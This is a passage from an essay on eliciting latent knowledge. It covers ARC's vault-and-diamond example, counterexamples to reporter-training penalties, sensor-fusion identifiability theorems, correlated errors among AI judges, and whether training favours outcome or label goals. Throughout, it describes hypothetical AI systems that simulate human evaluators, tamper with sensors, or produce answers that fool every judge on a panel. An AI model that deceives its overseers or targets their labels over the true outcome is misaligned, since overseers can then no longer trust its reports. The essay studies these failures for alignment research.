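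The budget also limits work on the mismatch. People who had the best net could study it directly, which Christiano and colleagues compare to receiving the code of our universe from aliens who run it as a simulation. Working out the code from scratch might have taken tens of thousands of years, but finding the parts that correspond to familiar objects might take only a few, because the right match could be obvious once somebody found it. Developers would not have years to spend on each predictor, though, and nobody can yet describe how people would recognise the right match in an arbitrary net. That leaves developers with a model that predicts well and no way to use it to find out about the diamond, which was the original problem.

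Christiano and colleagues conclude that better labels are not enough on their own and that something else must favour the direct translator. They try penalising a reporter for its complexity, its computation and its use of variables that the predictor calculates late, but they find counterexamples to these penalties too.

### How much a counterexample proves

A successful counterexample shows that a training method could fail in some possible world, but not how likely that failure is, so it supports only the weak conclusion of the regress argument.

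The breaker's stories can be very strange. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* considers a plan to install extra cameras and microphones whose readings the AI never has to predict, so that only the human evaluators see them. The AI might notice where the new sensors are, and the human simulator could then predict their readings as well. Adding still more sensors might not help, because an AI could secretly build tiny machines that replace everything in the room with copies. If a suspicious owner cracked an egg, the machines would imitate the sound and quickly make a yolk. The note explicitly claims only that such failures are possible.

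Christiano and colleagues want a method that survives even this, for several reasons. A method that relies on people outsmarting the AI might work until AI reaches roughly human level and then fail soon afterwards, perhaps with little warning. Experiments may not reveal the problem in time, because today's models are too weak to show it. Researchers can also reject many methods on paper in the time it would take to implement one. Finally, Christiano and colleagues hope that a worst-case solution might be easier to find than a practical one, because the worst cases can be so simple.

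These are good reasons for a research programme to use the standard, but not for using it to choose between imperfect methods. A scheme that fails only against an army of tiny machines is much safer than one that fails against a photograph, but both lose the game. The rules also favour the breaker. If the builder asks whether people could discover the crucial fact through some experiment, the breaker can keep answering no, and the builder has to prove otherwise. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between science and gradient descent is only superficially plausible, and that a good argument might close it.

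The assumption that the predictor is a Bayes net matters here too. The paper says real predictors will likely be messier, which probably wouldn't make the problem easier but could change when it appears. For example, a method that works for Bayes nets with up to a billion parameters might work for a messy AI with up to a trillion, because most of the AI's parameters wouldn't belong to a single model of the world. That thousandfold difference could matter a great deal to a developer.

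According to *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, most people who expect alignment to go well seem to hold one of two views. Some think that a reporter trained on easy questions will probably answer hard ones honestly too. Others expect to manage with weaker AI systems, whose work people can check, until those systems help find a better method. The counterexamples don't refute either view.

Their practical advice also uses imperfect labels well. If someone handed them a powerful AI without much preparation, they would train many reporters using different people, different degrees of caution and deliberately tricky cases, and treat a plan as suspect if any reporter detected tampering. They reason that when reporters disagree, the reassuring ones are more likely to be simulating humans. This would stop working if training rewarded a reporter for being alarming or different from the others. It also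 needs at least one reporter that detects the tampering, and better labels might make that more likely but would not guarantee it.

### The prize entries

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for strategies that might do better. The centre later reported that it had received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, in 32 prizes of up to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. To win a prize, a proposal had to get past every counterexample the centre had already listed. The judges then described a further counterexample to each family of winners, so none of the winning proposals was a solution.

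One group of entries tried to use the regress to help the builder. Let H(1), H(2), ... be a series of increasingly careful evaluators whose judgements eventually become correct. The builder trains the reporter on labels from H(1) to H(N) and hopes that it will extrapolate to the truth. But the reporter might learn to imitate H(M), an evaluator slightly later in the series than H(N). If H(M) would still miss some tampering, the reporter would miss it too.

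The builder could tag every label with the number of the evaluator who gave it. A reporter that always imitated H(M) would then do badly on the early labels, because it wouldn't reproduce the early evaluators' mistakes. But the simplest way to fit all the tagged labels may be to model the process that produced them. If there were only three evaluators and somebody asked for the answer of evaluator number 1,000, such a model might treat the number as a typing error and predict whatever label usually follows a typing error.

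Training on realistic simulations would avoid human labels altogether. The centre objects that nobody can build simulations that are varied and realistic enough, and that honesty in simulations might not carry over to the real world.

Several prizewinners kept the labels unchanged and tried to make training prefer the direct translator. Sam Marks proposed penalising reporters whose answers jump when the world has hardly changed. For example, a robber might raise a screen in front of the camera in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames. The human simulator reports a theft nine times and then reports that all is well, while the direct translator gives much the same answer throughout. But the penalty requires a measure of how much the world has changed, and the obvious one is how much the predictor's internal state has changed.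 If the predictor stores facts as sentences, inserting the word "not" barely changes its state but greatly changes what that state represents, so the direct translator's answer would jump and be penalised.

Another winning group proposed to train a series of reporters alongside gradually stronger predictors. Direct translation might be the simplest way to answer questions about a very simple predictor, and small updates might then keep the reporter translating directly as the predictor grew stronger. The breaker replies that the predictor could acquire a new way of predicting, as if it had switched from modelling objects to modelling cells in the Game of Life. The reporter would then need a new translation, and simulating a human might be easier than learning one.

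The centre found many tricks and counterexamples that were new to it, but most entries explored approaches it had already considered. The contest added to the list of failed proposals but did not change the conclusion about labels.

### After the search for labels

By 2026, the centre had moved to a different plan. Christiano returned that year as its executive director. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he argues that penalising bad behaviour in training may leave a system that still seeks reward and tries harder to avoid the penalties. He sees no way to penalise this by training on behaviour alone. The centre hopes instead to explain how a network's internal workings produce its behaviour in training, use those explanations to predict what it will do elsewhere, and train against the predictions.

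This plan tries to avoid the step that every labeller depended on. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center describes a "mechanistic" method as one that never assumes that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. In his example, each number below 2³⁰ scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. Someone who samples m numbers adds up their scores and divides by m, which assumes that the rest are similar. A mechanistic estimate starts from an argument that the average should be about zero and lets each checked number count only for itself, so it divides the same sum by 2³⁰. By this standard, a million correct answers from a reporter would be no evidence about its next one. The researcher allows ordinary sampling of the outside world because nature hasn't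 been optimised to fool anyone, whereas training may have shaped a network to do so.

The results so far cover much simpler cases than the vault. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) does what its title describes for a simple kind of neural network at initialization, before any training. The part of the programme most relevant to the diamond is mechanistic anomaly detection, which would check whether an outcome looks good for the usual reasons. The Alignment Research Center researcher writes that it is "mostly on the back burner" and that nobody has stated it as a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

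In 2021, Christiano and colleagues hoped for significant progress within a year, and Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives the centre about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete. These are estimates of different things, so they don't show that he has become more pessimistic. He also thinks it 20–30% likely that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI reaches that level.

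## How many measurements it takes to identify a hidden fact

The labellers in *Eliciting latent knowledge* replaced one another, so the reporter always learned from whoever was best informed. The vault's owners could instead keep all their fallible measurements and compare them. A few measurements can determine a fact that nobody observes directly, if the owners know enough about how those measurements go wrong. Several theorems establish how much they would need to know.

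### Learning about a reward from somewhere else

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies an agent that moves among a finite number of states, each with a true reward between 0 and 1. The agent observes only the output of a corruption function, which can change the reward differently in each state. In one example, a house robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and gives the maximum reading.

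Suppose the designers can't rule out any true reward or any kind of corruption. Then every world the robot might be in has a mirror world where each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes so that the readings stay the same. The robot can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves the same way in both. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at every step, so it can't do well in both. Everitt and colleagues measure failure by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent collects than one that knew which world it was in. Under their no-free-lunch theorem, no agent's worst-case regret can be less than half that of the worst possible agent.

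They don't find this surprising, because designers who allow every kind of corruption have assumed no connection between the readings and the truth. So they add the assumption that the designers know that certain states, such as being back in the lab, are safe, and that at most q of the other states are corrupt.

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent can still fail badly. Everitt and colleagues construct easy environments with at most two corrupt states in which its average regret per step approaches 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. With a hundred such states, the limit is 0.99 out of a possible 1. The same happens to an agent that values readings only as evidence about the true reward. The robot learns about the shower only while standing in it, so it never gets a reading that contradicts the false one.

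Their positive theorem lets the robot learn about a state from other states. It might ask somebody in the kitchen whether showering is any good. Whether an observation is corrupt now depends on where the robot is, and not on which state it is learning about. The theorem assumes that the robot can get from any state to any other, and that its observations are correct in every safe state and in all but at most q of the rest. The robot can then learn the true reward of every state in a finite expected time if, for each state, at least one of these conditions holds:

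- The robot can observe that state's reward from a safe state.
- The robot can observe it from more than 2q states.

The robot can trust a report it receives in a safe state. Otherwise it takes a majority vote, which is right because at most q reports are false and the true ones, which all agree, outnumber them. Three reports are always enough if at most one state is corrupt, and 21 are enough if at most ten are. When at most one state is corrupt, two reports are enough if they match, because two false reports would require two corrupt states. If they differ, the robot needs a third.

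The bound on the expected time is finite but can be very large. The proof uses a robot that wanders at random, and with 4 actions, 100 states and an average of at most 10 steps between any two states, the bound is about 4 × 10¹⁹ steps. A robot that chose its actions more carefully would presumably be much quicker.

The vault's owners could set up observation posts in the same way and believe the majority. They need not assume anything about how the corrupt posts misreport, and the false reports may even be coordinated. But they need a value for q, and they can't get it from the reports. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent can't distinguish a world with no corruption from one in which every state is corrupt in a consistent way. If the AI can corrupt any post the owners build, q rises with each new post, and the number of posts will never be more than twice q.

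The theorem also covers a narrower problem than the regress does. Everitt and colleagues consider its assumption natural for faulty senses, where the error depends on the robot's location. They think the case of a supervisor who misjudges what she sees needs a different analysis. If she mistakes a glass copy for the diamond, taking the robot back to the lab to ask her won't help.

An agent can limit the damage from false readings without identifying them. Everitt and colleagues consider an agent that picks at random among all the states whose readings exceed a threshold, instead of going for the highest. Its average regret is at most about 0.06 if at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, good states are plentiful, and the agent can stay in any state it chooses. This works because there are many good states to choose from, but the designers must again know a limit on the corruption in advance.

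### Three sensors that make mistakes

In the majority vote, the honest posts never make mistakes, but real inspectors and medical tests do. Doctors often have no gold standard (a test that is always right) to check a medical test against. Statisticians have therefore worked out how to estimate the error rates of several tests from their results alone. The main assumption is conditional independence, which means that once the hidden fact is given, knowing one measurement's errors doesn't help predict another's.

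Suppose the diamond is in the vault in half of all cases, and three sensors report whether it is there. The diamond's true state and each sensor's reading are coded as +1 for present and −1 for absent. Whether or not the diamond is there, the sensors are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, though the owners don't know these numbers. A sensor with accuracy a has a correlation of 2a − 1 with the diamond's true state, so the three correlations are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4.

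The owners can't observe those correlations, but they can observe how often the sensors agree with each other. With conditional independence, the correlation between two sensors is the product of their correlations with the diamond:

- Sensors 1 and 2: 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48
- Sensors 1 and 3: 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32
- Sensors 2 and 3: 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24

Multiplying the two correlations that involve sensor 1 and dividing by the one that doesn't gives 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. The contributions of sensors 2 and 3 cancel, so this is the square of sensor 1's correlation with the diamond. That correlation is therefore 0.8 or −0.8, and the sensor is right 90% or 10% of the time. The owners can find the other sensors' accuracy the same way.

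The two solutions remain because the readings would look the same if every sensor were usually wrong and the owners had swapped the names "present" and "absent". The owners can remove the ambiguity by assuming that one particular sensor is better than chance. Two sensors would not have been enough, because a correlation of 0.48 between them fits accuracies of 90% and 80% but also fits 100% and 74%.

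Knowing the sensors' accuracies doesn't always reveal whether the diamond is there. If all three sensors show a diamond, the odds that it is there are 9 × 4 × 7/3, or 84 to 1. If the best sensor shows a diamond and the other two don't, the probability that it is there is about 49%, so the two weaker sensors together slightly outweigh the best one.

The method also works when the diamond isn't present exactly half the time and a sensor misses diamonds more often than it falsely reports them. There are then seven unknowns: how often the diamond is present, and two error rates for each of the three sensors. Three sensors can produce eight patterns of readings, whose frequencies add up to 1, so the owners have seven independent numbers. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) gives a practical way to fit such a model. The algorithm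 starts with a guess about every case, such as the majority vote, and estimates each observer's error rates from those guesses. It then revises the guesses, giving more weight to the observers who now seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

*Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) shows that two tests are enough if they are given to two populations in which the disease is not equally common. Each population supplies three independent frequencies, and the total of six matches the number of unknowns if the tests have the same error rates in both populations. *Identifiability of Parameters in Latent Structure Models with Many Observed Variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2009) covers hidden facts with more than two values. For almost every combination of error rates, three two-valued tests are enough to identify a hidden fact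 with two values, and five are enough for one with four.

Errors that the sensors share can badly distort the estimates of their accuracy. Suppose sensors 2 and 3 make some of the same mistakes, which raises their correlation from 0.24 to 0.40 while everything else stays the same. The estimated accuracy of sensor 1 is then 81% instead of 90%, and that of sensor 2 is 89% instead of 80%. The second-best sensor appears to be the best because the shared mistakes increase its agreement with sensor 3.

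### A display that fools every sensor

Suppose a thief now puts a screen between the sensors and the pedestal. The screen shows a diamond half the time, and it matches what is in the vault in 75% of cases. The sensors read the screen as accurately as they used to read the pedestal.

When the screen is wrong, all three sensors tend to be wrong about the diamond together, so their errors are independent given the screen but no longer independent given the diamond. The correlations between the sensors are again 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so the calculation again gives accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, which are correct for the screen. Sensor 1's correlation with the screen is 0.8, but the screen's correlation with the diamond is only 0.5. Sensor 1's correlation with the diamond is therefore 0.4, which means it is right about the diamond 70% of the time.

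| How often the screen matches the vault | Accuracies the method finds | Real accuracies for the diamond |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90%, 80%, 70% | 90%, 80%, 70% |
| 90% | 90%, 80%, 70% | 82%, 74%, 66% |
| 75% | 90%, 80%, 70% | 70%, 65%, 60% |
| 50% | 90%, 80%, 70% | 50%, 50%, 50% |

The sensor readings have the same statistics in every row, so no calculation on them can distinguish the rows. The method finds whatever common cause makes the errors independent, and the owners assumed that this was the diamond. Philosophers who hold that a thought is about the common cause of its evidence face the same difficulty. If the owners used the method's verdicts as training labels, a diamond shown on the screen would usually count as a success. A thief could get the same result without a screen by leaving a glass copy, if the sensors all go by appearance.

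More sensors of the same kind would not help, and the method might not recognise a single better one. Suppose an inspector walks behind the screen and is right about the diamond 90% of the time, while the screen matches the vault in 75% of cases. His reports correlate with the three sensors at 0.32, 0.24 and 0.16. A single hidden variable, the screen, still explains all the readings. The inspector agrees with the screen only 70% of the time, so the method rates him equal to the worst sensor, even though he is the best measurement of the diamond.

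If a second inspector of the same quality also goes behind the screen, his reports correlate at 0.64 with the first inspector's. If the screen were the only hidden variable, the correlation would be only 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so the owners can now tell that there are two. The same calculation, applied to the two inspectors and sensor 1, gives 0.64 × 0.32 / 0.32 = 0.64, which correctly puts the first inspector at 90%.

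The owners still have to decide which hidden variable represents the diamond. The numbers would be the same if the sensors had a clear view of the vault and both inspectors were relying on a forged report. To choose between these explanations, the owners need to know something about screens and inspectors that isn't in the readings.

*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in combining scores from AI judges, language models that rate the work of other models. It assumes that the scores depend on the true quality of an answer and on hidden confounders, such as a shared bias toward long answers. In the simplest version, quality and a single confounder each have two values, giving four hidden situations. If the judges fall into three groups whose scores are independent of one another given the situation, the method can recover how common each situation is and the average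 scores in it. Across 12 public benchmarks, it reduced error by up to 26.8% compared with other ways of combining the scores.

But the mathematics doesn't show which of the recovered factors is quality. Zhao and colleagues usually assume it is the factor that causes the strongest shared variation among the judges, because they expect confounders to be weaker or to affect only some judges. That may well be reasonable when the confounder is a liking for long answers, but it would be wrong when the confounder is a screen that fools every sensor. The method could not even separate the four situations in that case, because the sensors behave the same way whether or not there is a diamond behind the screen.

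When the assumption looks doubtful, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of answers that people have rated. This can work well if the raters can see what the judges missed. In the vault, somebody has to look behind the screen, and the owners then depend on that person's report to identify the diamond.

### Correcting for what the evaluator believed

If the owners knew what a fooled evaluator believed she was seeing, they could still learn from her verdict. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) starts from an experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it even when it only appeared to hold a ball. Someone who knew that these people believed the hand had grasped the ball could conclude that they liked grasping, and could reward actual grasping instead.

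They assume that a person judges behaviour by its features. She multiplies how much of each feature she believes is present by a fixed weight, then adds the results to get her score. The true value is the same weighted sum, calculated from how much of each feature is actually present. The designers know both the real and the believed features but not her weights.

In a two-feature version of their example about computer code, the evaluator gives a weight of +1 to a program that works and −2 to a security hole.

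| Program | Real features | What the evaluator believes | Her score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | works | works | +1 | +1 |
| B | works, has a well-hidden hole | works | +1 | −1 |
| C | works, has an obvious hole | works, has a hole | −1 | −1 |

Programs A and B show that her weight on working code is +1, but her weight on security holes could still be −2, 0 or +5. A system that guessed +5 would try to add holes. Program C shows that the weight is −2, because the two weights must add up to −1. The designers can then work out that program B is worth −1, although she gave it +1 and never learned about the hole.

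Lang and Forré prove a general formula for the ambiguity that remains. Let E be the linear map from weights to the evaluator's scores, Λ the map from weights to true values, and V the space of weights that the designers consider possible. The remaining ambiguity is Λ(ker E ∩ V), where ker E contains every change to the weights that leaves all the scores the same. This is the set of differences in true value that can't be detected from her scores. It vanishes exactly when every undetectable change within V also leaves all the true values the same.

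A simpler condition is enough to remove the ambiguity, namely that the real features of every possible behaviour are a linear combination of feature lists that the evaluator at some point believed she saw. With programs A and B, her only list is (1, 0), for working code without a hole. Program C adds (1, 1), and the designers can build any combination of the two features from these two lists. In another of Lang and Forré's examples, four stories are enough to recover how much a child likes four features of stories. Three are enough if the designers know that the child's liking for scary stories is the exact opposite of her liking for moral lessons.

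So designers can still identify an evaluator's goal when she is wrong about some cases, which counts against the simplest form of the regress argument. But they must know what she believed. If they thought she had noticed the hole in program B, they would conclude from programs A and B that she doesn't mind security holes. They must also be able to find the hidden hole, or they couldn't tell that program B has the same real features as program C. In the vault example, they would need to know that the inspector saw a glass copy and took it for the diamond.

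Lang and Forré accept that nobody will have an exact model of a person's beliefs. They suggest using a broader model that can represent everything the exact one can, perhaps built from the internal features of a large AI model. A broader model leaves at least as much ambiguity, but if it leaves none, the inference is still correct. They haven't tested this. It would work if a linear map could translate the AI's features into the person's while staying consistent with her beliefs, so an ontology mismatch could make it fail.

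### How independent AI evaluators are

Developers increasingly use several AI judges where human review would be too slow or expensive, and they often treat agreement among the judges as strong evidence. Using several judges also makes it possible to measure how closely real evaluators meet the independence assumption.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares language models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time by chance. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and about 13%. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, as did accurate models from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues,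 2025) reports the same trend among 130 models, using a measure of similarity that adjusts for the agreement expected from accuracy alone.

These shared mistakes affect the verdicts. Kim and colleagues found that a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it accepts a wrong answer if it would have given the same one. Goel and colleagues found that all nine of their judges favoured models similar to themselves, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. A learner that resembles its judge could presumably also predict the judge's mistakes easily, which would favour the label goal.

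A common measure of the loss of independence is the number of independent judges a panel is equivalent to. For n judges with an average error correlation of ρ, this number is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). Adding judges can't raise it above 1/ρ, so a correlation of 0.39 limits any panel to the equivalent of about 2.6 independent judges.

Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applied this formula to nine models, from seven families, that judged how pairs of sentences relate. *SynthAVE* (2026) applied it to 21 model-prompt combinations that checked product descriptions. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim's *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared small open-weight models, which anyone can download, with some of the strongest commercial ones.

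| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven model families (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Models and prompts combined (*SynthAVE*) | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Five open-weight models with two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six commercial and five open-weight models (Hossain and colleagues) | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

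The three strong models come from different companies, and each is right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Question difficulty doesn't seem to explain this, because the average correlation between the commercial models hardly changed when Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how difficult each question was for the open-weight models. The correlation between strong and weak models was much lower, at 0.07, which is why the mixed panel has the highest number in the table.

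That number measures how much independent information a panel provides, and Hossain and colleagues warn that it doesn't predict how often the majority will be right. The three strong judges provide only as much information as 1.4 independent judges, but their majority was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the mixed panel. A developer who wanted the most accurate labels on those questions would choose the three strong judges, though one worried about a blind spot that all three share might prefer the mixed panel.

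Kohli argues that better ways of combining votes can't solve the problem. Dawid and Skene's method scored 70.7% on his main dataset, below the 72.0% of a simple majority vote, as one might expect when a method gives judges more weight for agreeing, even if they share mistakes. Across all his datasets, the methods that gave stable results closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would achieve. But he did not test Zhao and colleagues' method, which is designed to model the causes of shared mistakes, and the formula for the equivalent number of independent judges assumes that every vote counts equally. His conclusion that no weighting scheme could extract a third independent vote is therefore stronger than his evidence. His panel also did no better than its best single member, whereas the panel in *SynthAVE* beat all of its members.

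People share mistakes too. Kohli estimates that panels of ten human annotators are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, about twice the figure for his nine models. He simulated the panels by drawing labels from the same pool of annotators whose majority defined the right answers, which probably favors the humans.

All these studies measured errors against labels that the researchers trusted. Without those labels, the researchers would have seen only that the judges agreed, and could not have told whether the judges were right. The questions came from ordinary test sets and were not chosen to deceive the judges. Yet all nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one if their errors had been independent. If wrong answers that fool the whole panel were anywhere near that common, an AI rewarded for answers that every judge accepts would not have to search long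 to find one.

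## Whether training prefers the outcome or the label

An AI might be able to fool every judge on a panel but never try. Whether it tries depends on the goal it learned in training, which is the subject of premise 4. When the outcome goal and the label goal fit the data equally well, inductive bias determines which one the AI learns. It is natural to hope for a bias toward simple solutions, because the diamond seems simpler than any procedure for checking on it.

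### The price of a longer stack

Suppose, using invented numbers, that it takes 300 bits to describe "the diamond is in the vault" and 400 bits to describe how an inspector reaches his verdict. With one inspector, the label goal takes 100 more bits to describe than the outcome goal. With ten, it takes 3,700 more, because describing all the inspectors takes 4,000 bits while describing the diamond still takes 300. A Bayesian learner that favours simplicity halves a hypothesis's starting odds for every extra bit, so each added inspector makes the label goal less probable by a factor of 2⁴⁰⁰. If this is right, the regress helps the owners.

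But the learner may not need to describe the stack at all. Christiano and colleagues note that the vault's predictor needs a good model of human behaviour anyway, and that a reporter trained with the predictor would almost inevitably reuse this model. Once the model covers the inspectors, the label goal only has to pick out one place in it, "whatever gets recorded", which is as simple to specify with ten inspectors as with one.

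The outcome goal can be similarly shortened if the AI's model already has a variable for the diamond, because the goal can then point to that variable. Both goals are then pointers into the same model, and it isn't obvious which is shorter. If the model has no variable for diamonds, the diamond's pointer might be very long. Either way, hiring more inspectors no longer widens the gap in length between the two goals.

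The original argument still works for a learner that doesn't already have a model of the people training it. An agent in CoinRun would have to build that model from nothing, and doing so wouldn't help it play. A language model has usually read about inspectors, audits and reinforcement learning before anyone starts rewarding it, so it could probably learn to target the label with little extra learning. Evidence that small agents prefer outcomes would therefore be weak evidence about large models.

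### How many cases a head start is worth

Suppose the outcome goal really is simpler, by 500 bits. For a Bayesian learner, the total cost of a hypothesis is the length of its description plus its log loss on the data. The label goal starts 500 bits behind and gains I(L;X|O) bits per case on average, so it draws level after

n = 500 / I(L;X|O) cases.

When 1% of the labels are wrong and the learner can predict every error, the label goal gains 0.081 bits per case and overtakes the outcome goal after about 6,200 cases. If only 0.1% of the labels are wrong, this takes about 44,000 cases. If the errors are unpredictable, the label goal never overtakes the outcome goal.

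The odds reverse abruptly. After 6,000 cases with 60 wrong labels, they still favour the outcome goal by about 39,000 to 1. After 6,400 cases with 64 wrong labels, they favour the label goal by about 138,000 to 1. Designers who checked at 6,000 cases would have no reason to expect the reversal unless they knew about the errors.

Christiano and colleagues describe the head start as a margin of error. If a training method favours the honest reporter when the data are perfect, it will also favour it when the data contain sufficiently few mistakes. The same arithmetic shows how many mistakes 500 bits can absorb, assuming the label goal predicts all of them:

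| Cases in training | Predictable mistakes the outcome goal survives | Highest tolerable error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 56 | about 1 in 180 |
| 1 million | 30 | about 1 in 33,000 |
| 1 billion | 18 | about 1 in 56 million |

The tolerable number of mistakes falls as the training set grows, because a mistake is more surprising when nearly everything else is right. Designers who collect more data therefore have to label it much more accurately. But people could plausibly track down a few dozen mistakes. Christiano and colleagues suggest looking at questions on which the two reporters would disagree, finding the training examples that most affect the answers, and relabelling or discarding them. The table is also rather pessimistic, since 18 mistakes in a billion may have no pattern that a learner could pick up.

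The calculation depends most on the 500-bit figure, which nobody has measured for any real system. If the label goal is simpler, it has the advantage before the first mistake.

### Four penalties

Designers can try to change what training favours. Christiano and colleagues considered adding a penalty to the reporter's loss that would be larger for the human simulator than for the direct translator. They assumed perfect labels, so training would select the reporter with the smaller penalty.

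One proposal is to penalise complexity, which designers can do by shrinking a network's weights or stopping training early. The human simulator has to contain a person's whole model of the world and a way of reasoning with it, while the direct translator needs only a rule for finding each human concept in the predictor. Designers could widen this difference by training a separate reporter for one question, such as which places contain diamonds, because the translator would then need rules for only a few concepts.

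This fails if the predictor is large enough. The human simulator's length depends only on the person it simulates, but the translator may get longer as the predictor's concepts move further from hers. If a predictor represents a room as molecules, a rule for counting people is already long, and it gets longer if the predictor uses atoms or fields instead. In the Game of Life example, the translator has to store the full pattern of cells for each object, so its length grows in proportion to their size. The rules for how objects move and collide grow more slowly, so the simulator could be shorter if the objects are large enough. Christiano and colleagues admit that nobody could keep adding layers of physics forever, but they think translation may already be complicated for existing networks.

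A penalty on computation time looks more promising. The human simulator has to work through the person's model to answer even one question, while the direct translator can look up what the predictor has already computed. The penalty might also help against the pointer to "whatever gets recorded", which is short to describe but can take a long time to compute, especially if several inspectors look at each case.

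A bigger predictor also makes looking things up take more computation. With 10¹³ variables, almost any answer might require checking many of them. If the simulator could reason perfectly with a fixed amount of computation, it would eventually need less than the translator. Perfect reasoning isn't achievable, but the simulator only needs to match the labels, and the training questions might not include any hard problem that the translator gets right and the simulator gets wrong. For example, both might fail to decode an encrypted message. Christiano and colleagues consider this their least convincing counterexample so far, and they leave open the possibility that a cleverly chosen set of questions would make honest translation take less computation than simulation.

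The proposed penalty on downstream variables relies on the order of the predictor's computation: it computes what happens in the room before it produces the predicted footage. A reporter that needs the footage is therefore suspect, and designers could penalize it for all the computation that produced the variables it reads. They would also have to penalize the reporter's own computation, or it could read only the earliest variables and redo the predictor's work.

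Suppose a robber takes the diamond and puts up a fake screen that tears long after he has gone. The direct translator can answer "no diamond" once the predictor has reached the theft. The human simulator can't answer until the predictor has reached the tear, because its answer depends on whether people will notice the theft.

In the counterexample, a different robber rigs the camera first and will steal the diamond only if he can do so without leaving a clue. Once he has rigged the camera, people will certainly believe the diamond is safe, but whether he will take it is still uncertain. A reporter can save time by answering "safe" as soon as it can show either that the diamond will be safe or that people will think so. If this shortcut ever saves time in training, the penalty favours a reporter that will miss the theft.

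That reporter would still be partly honest, because it translates directly except when it finds the shortcut. Christiano and colleagues find this encouraging. They see a less than 50% chance that better penalties could usually force a bad reporter to contain the direct translator in this way. If so, they hope designers could extract the translator and discard the shortcuts.

Another proposal is to penalise reporters that work with many different predictors. The human simulator uses only the footage, so it would work with almost any predictor, while a translator works with just one. But a bad reporter could memorise its own predictor and give nonsense answers with any other. Memorising the predictor is easy if it has a short description, as a simulation of a few physical laws might.

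Christiano and colleagues first thought that the hard part was finding any penalty that favoured the translator. After these attempts, they were no longer sure whether there was one fundamental difficulty or a different technical problem with each approach, which is a more hopeful conclusion than a list of counterexamples might suggest.

### A forbidden concept in disguise

Designers could instead forbid the label goal. In the strawberry example, Yudkowsky imagines an algorithm that must relate the object on the pedestal directly to the labels, without using its model of User2 or of anything pressing the button. He worries that the ban would only move the forbidden information. The learner might attribute very complicated properties to the object, and these might contain a model of User2's psychology. The concept would nominally be about strawberries, but it would include a plastic one that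 fooled her.

The learner has an incentive to do this only if it can predict some of her mistakes, and the earlier formula shows how strong the incentive is. Suppose it takes 2,000 bits to hide User2 inside the strawberry, on top of the original 500. With a gain of 0.081 bits per case, the ban delays the concept's win from about 6,200 cases to about 31,000.

Yudkowsky suggests several ways to do better. An algorithm might detect when its description of the strawberry starts to include facts that belong in its description of User2. Or designers could wait until the AI understands strawberries well enough and then prevent the concept from becoming more complicated. This limit could keep the disguise out no matter how many cases followed, but it would also stop the AI from correcting a concept that was too crude.

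He thinks the problem may well be solvable, and he proposes a toy version to test solutions. It would have a simulated User2 who makes regular mistakes, an AI that can press the button itself, and new ways of reaching the button that appear only after training. Without these new ways, an algorithm could pass the test just because it never had a chance to cheat.

### Concepts that any learner would find

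The counterexample to the complexity penalty works only if the predictor has no short way to refer to a diamond. Alignment researcher John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions suggests that such predictors might be rare. Natural abstractions are concepts that very different minds would arrive at because of how the world works.

John Wentworth explains this in *The Plan* (2025) using the example of gas in a box. Whenever two molecules collide, any uncertainty about their velocities grows, so an observer's detailed measurements soon become useless. The total energy, the number of molecules and the volume remain useful. These three numbers contain everything that helps predict the gas a short time later, whether the observer is a human, an alien or a superintelligence.

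One of his general results is that information can travel far or last long only if it is approximately conserved. Such information is also present in many places at once. An observer could estimate the energy of the gas from many different small regions, or from the same region at different times. If the information also accounts for everything the regions have in common, no other information travels between them.

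A diamond seems to fit this description, since it stays the same from one minute to the next and is recognisable from any side. An AI that models the vault would then probably have a concept of the diamond, and the pointer to it would be short.

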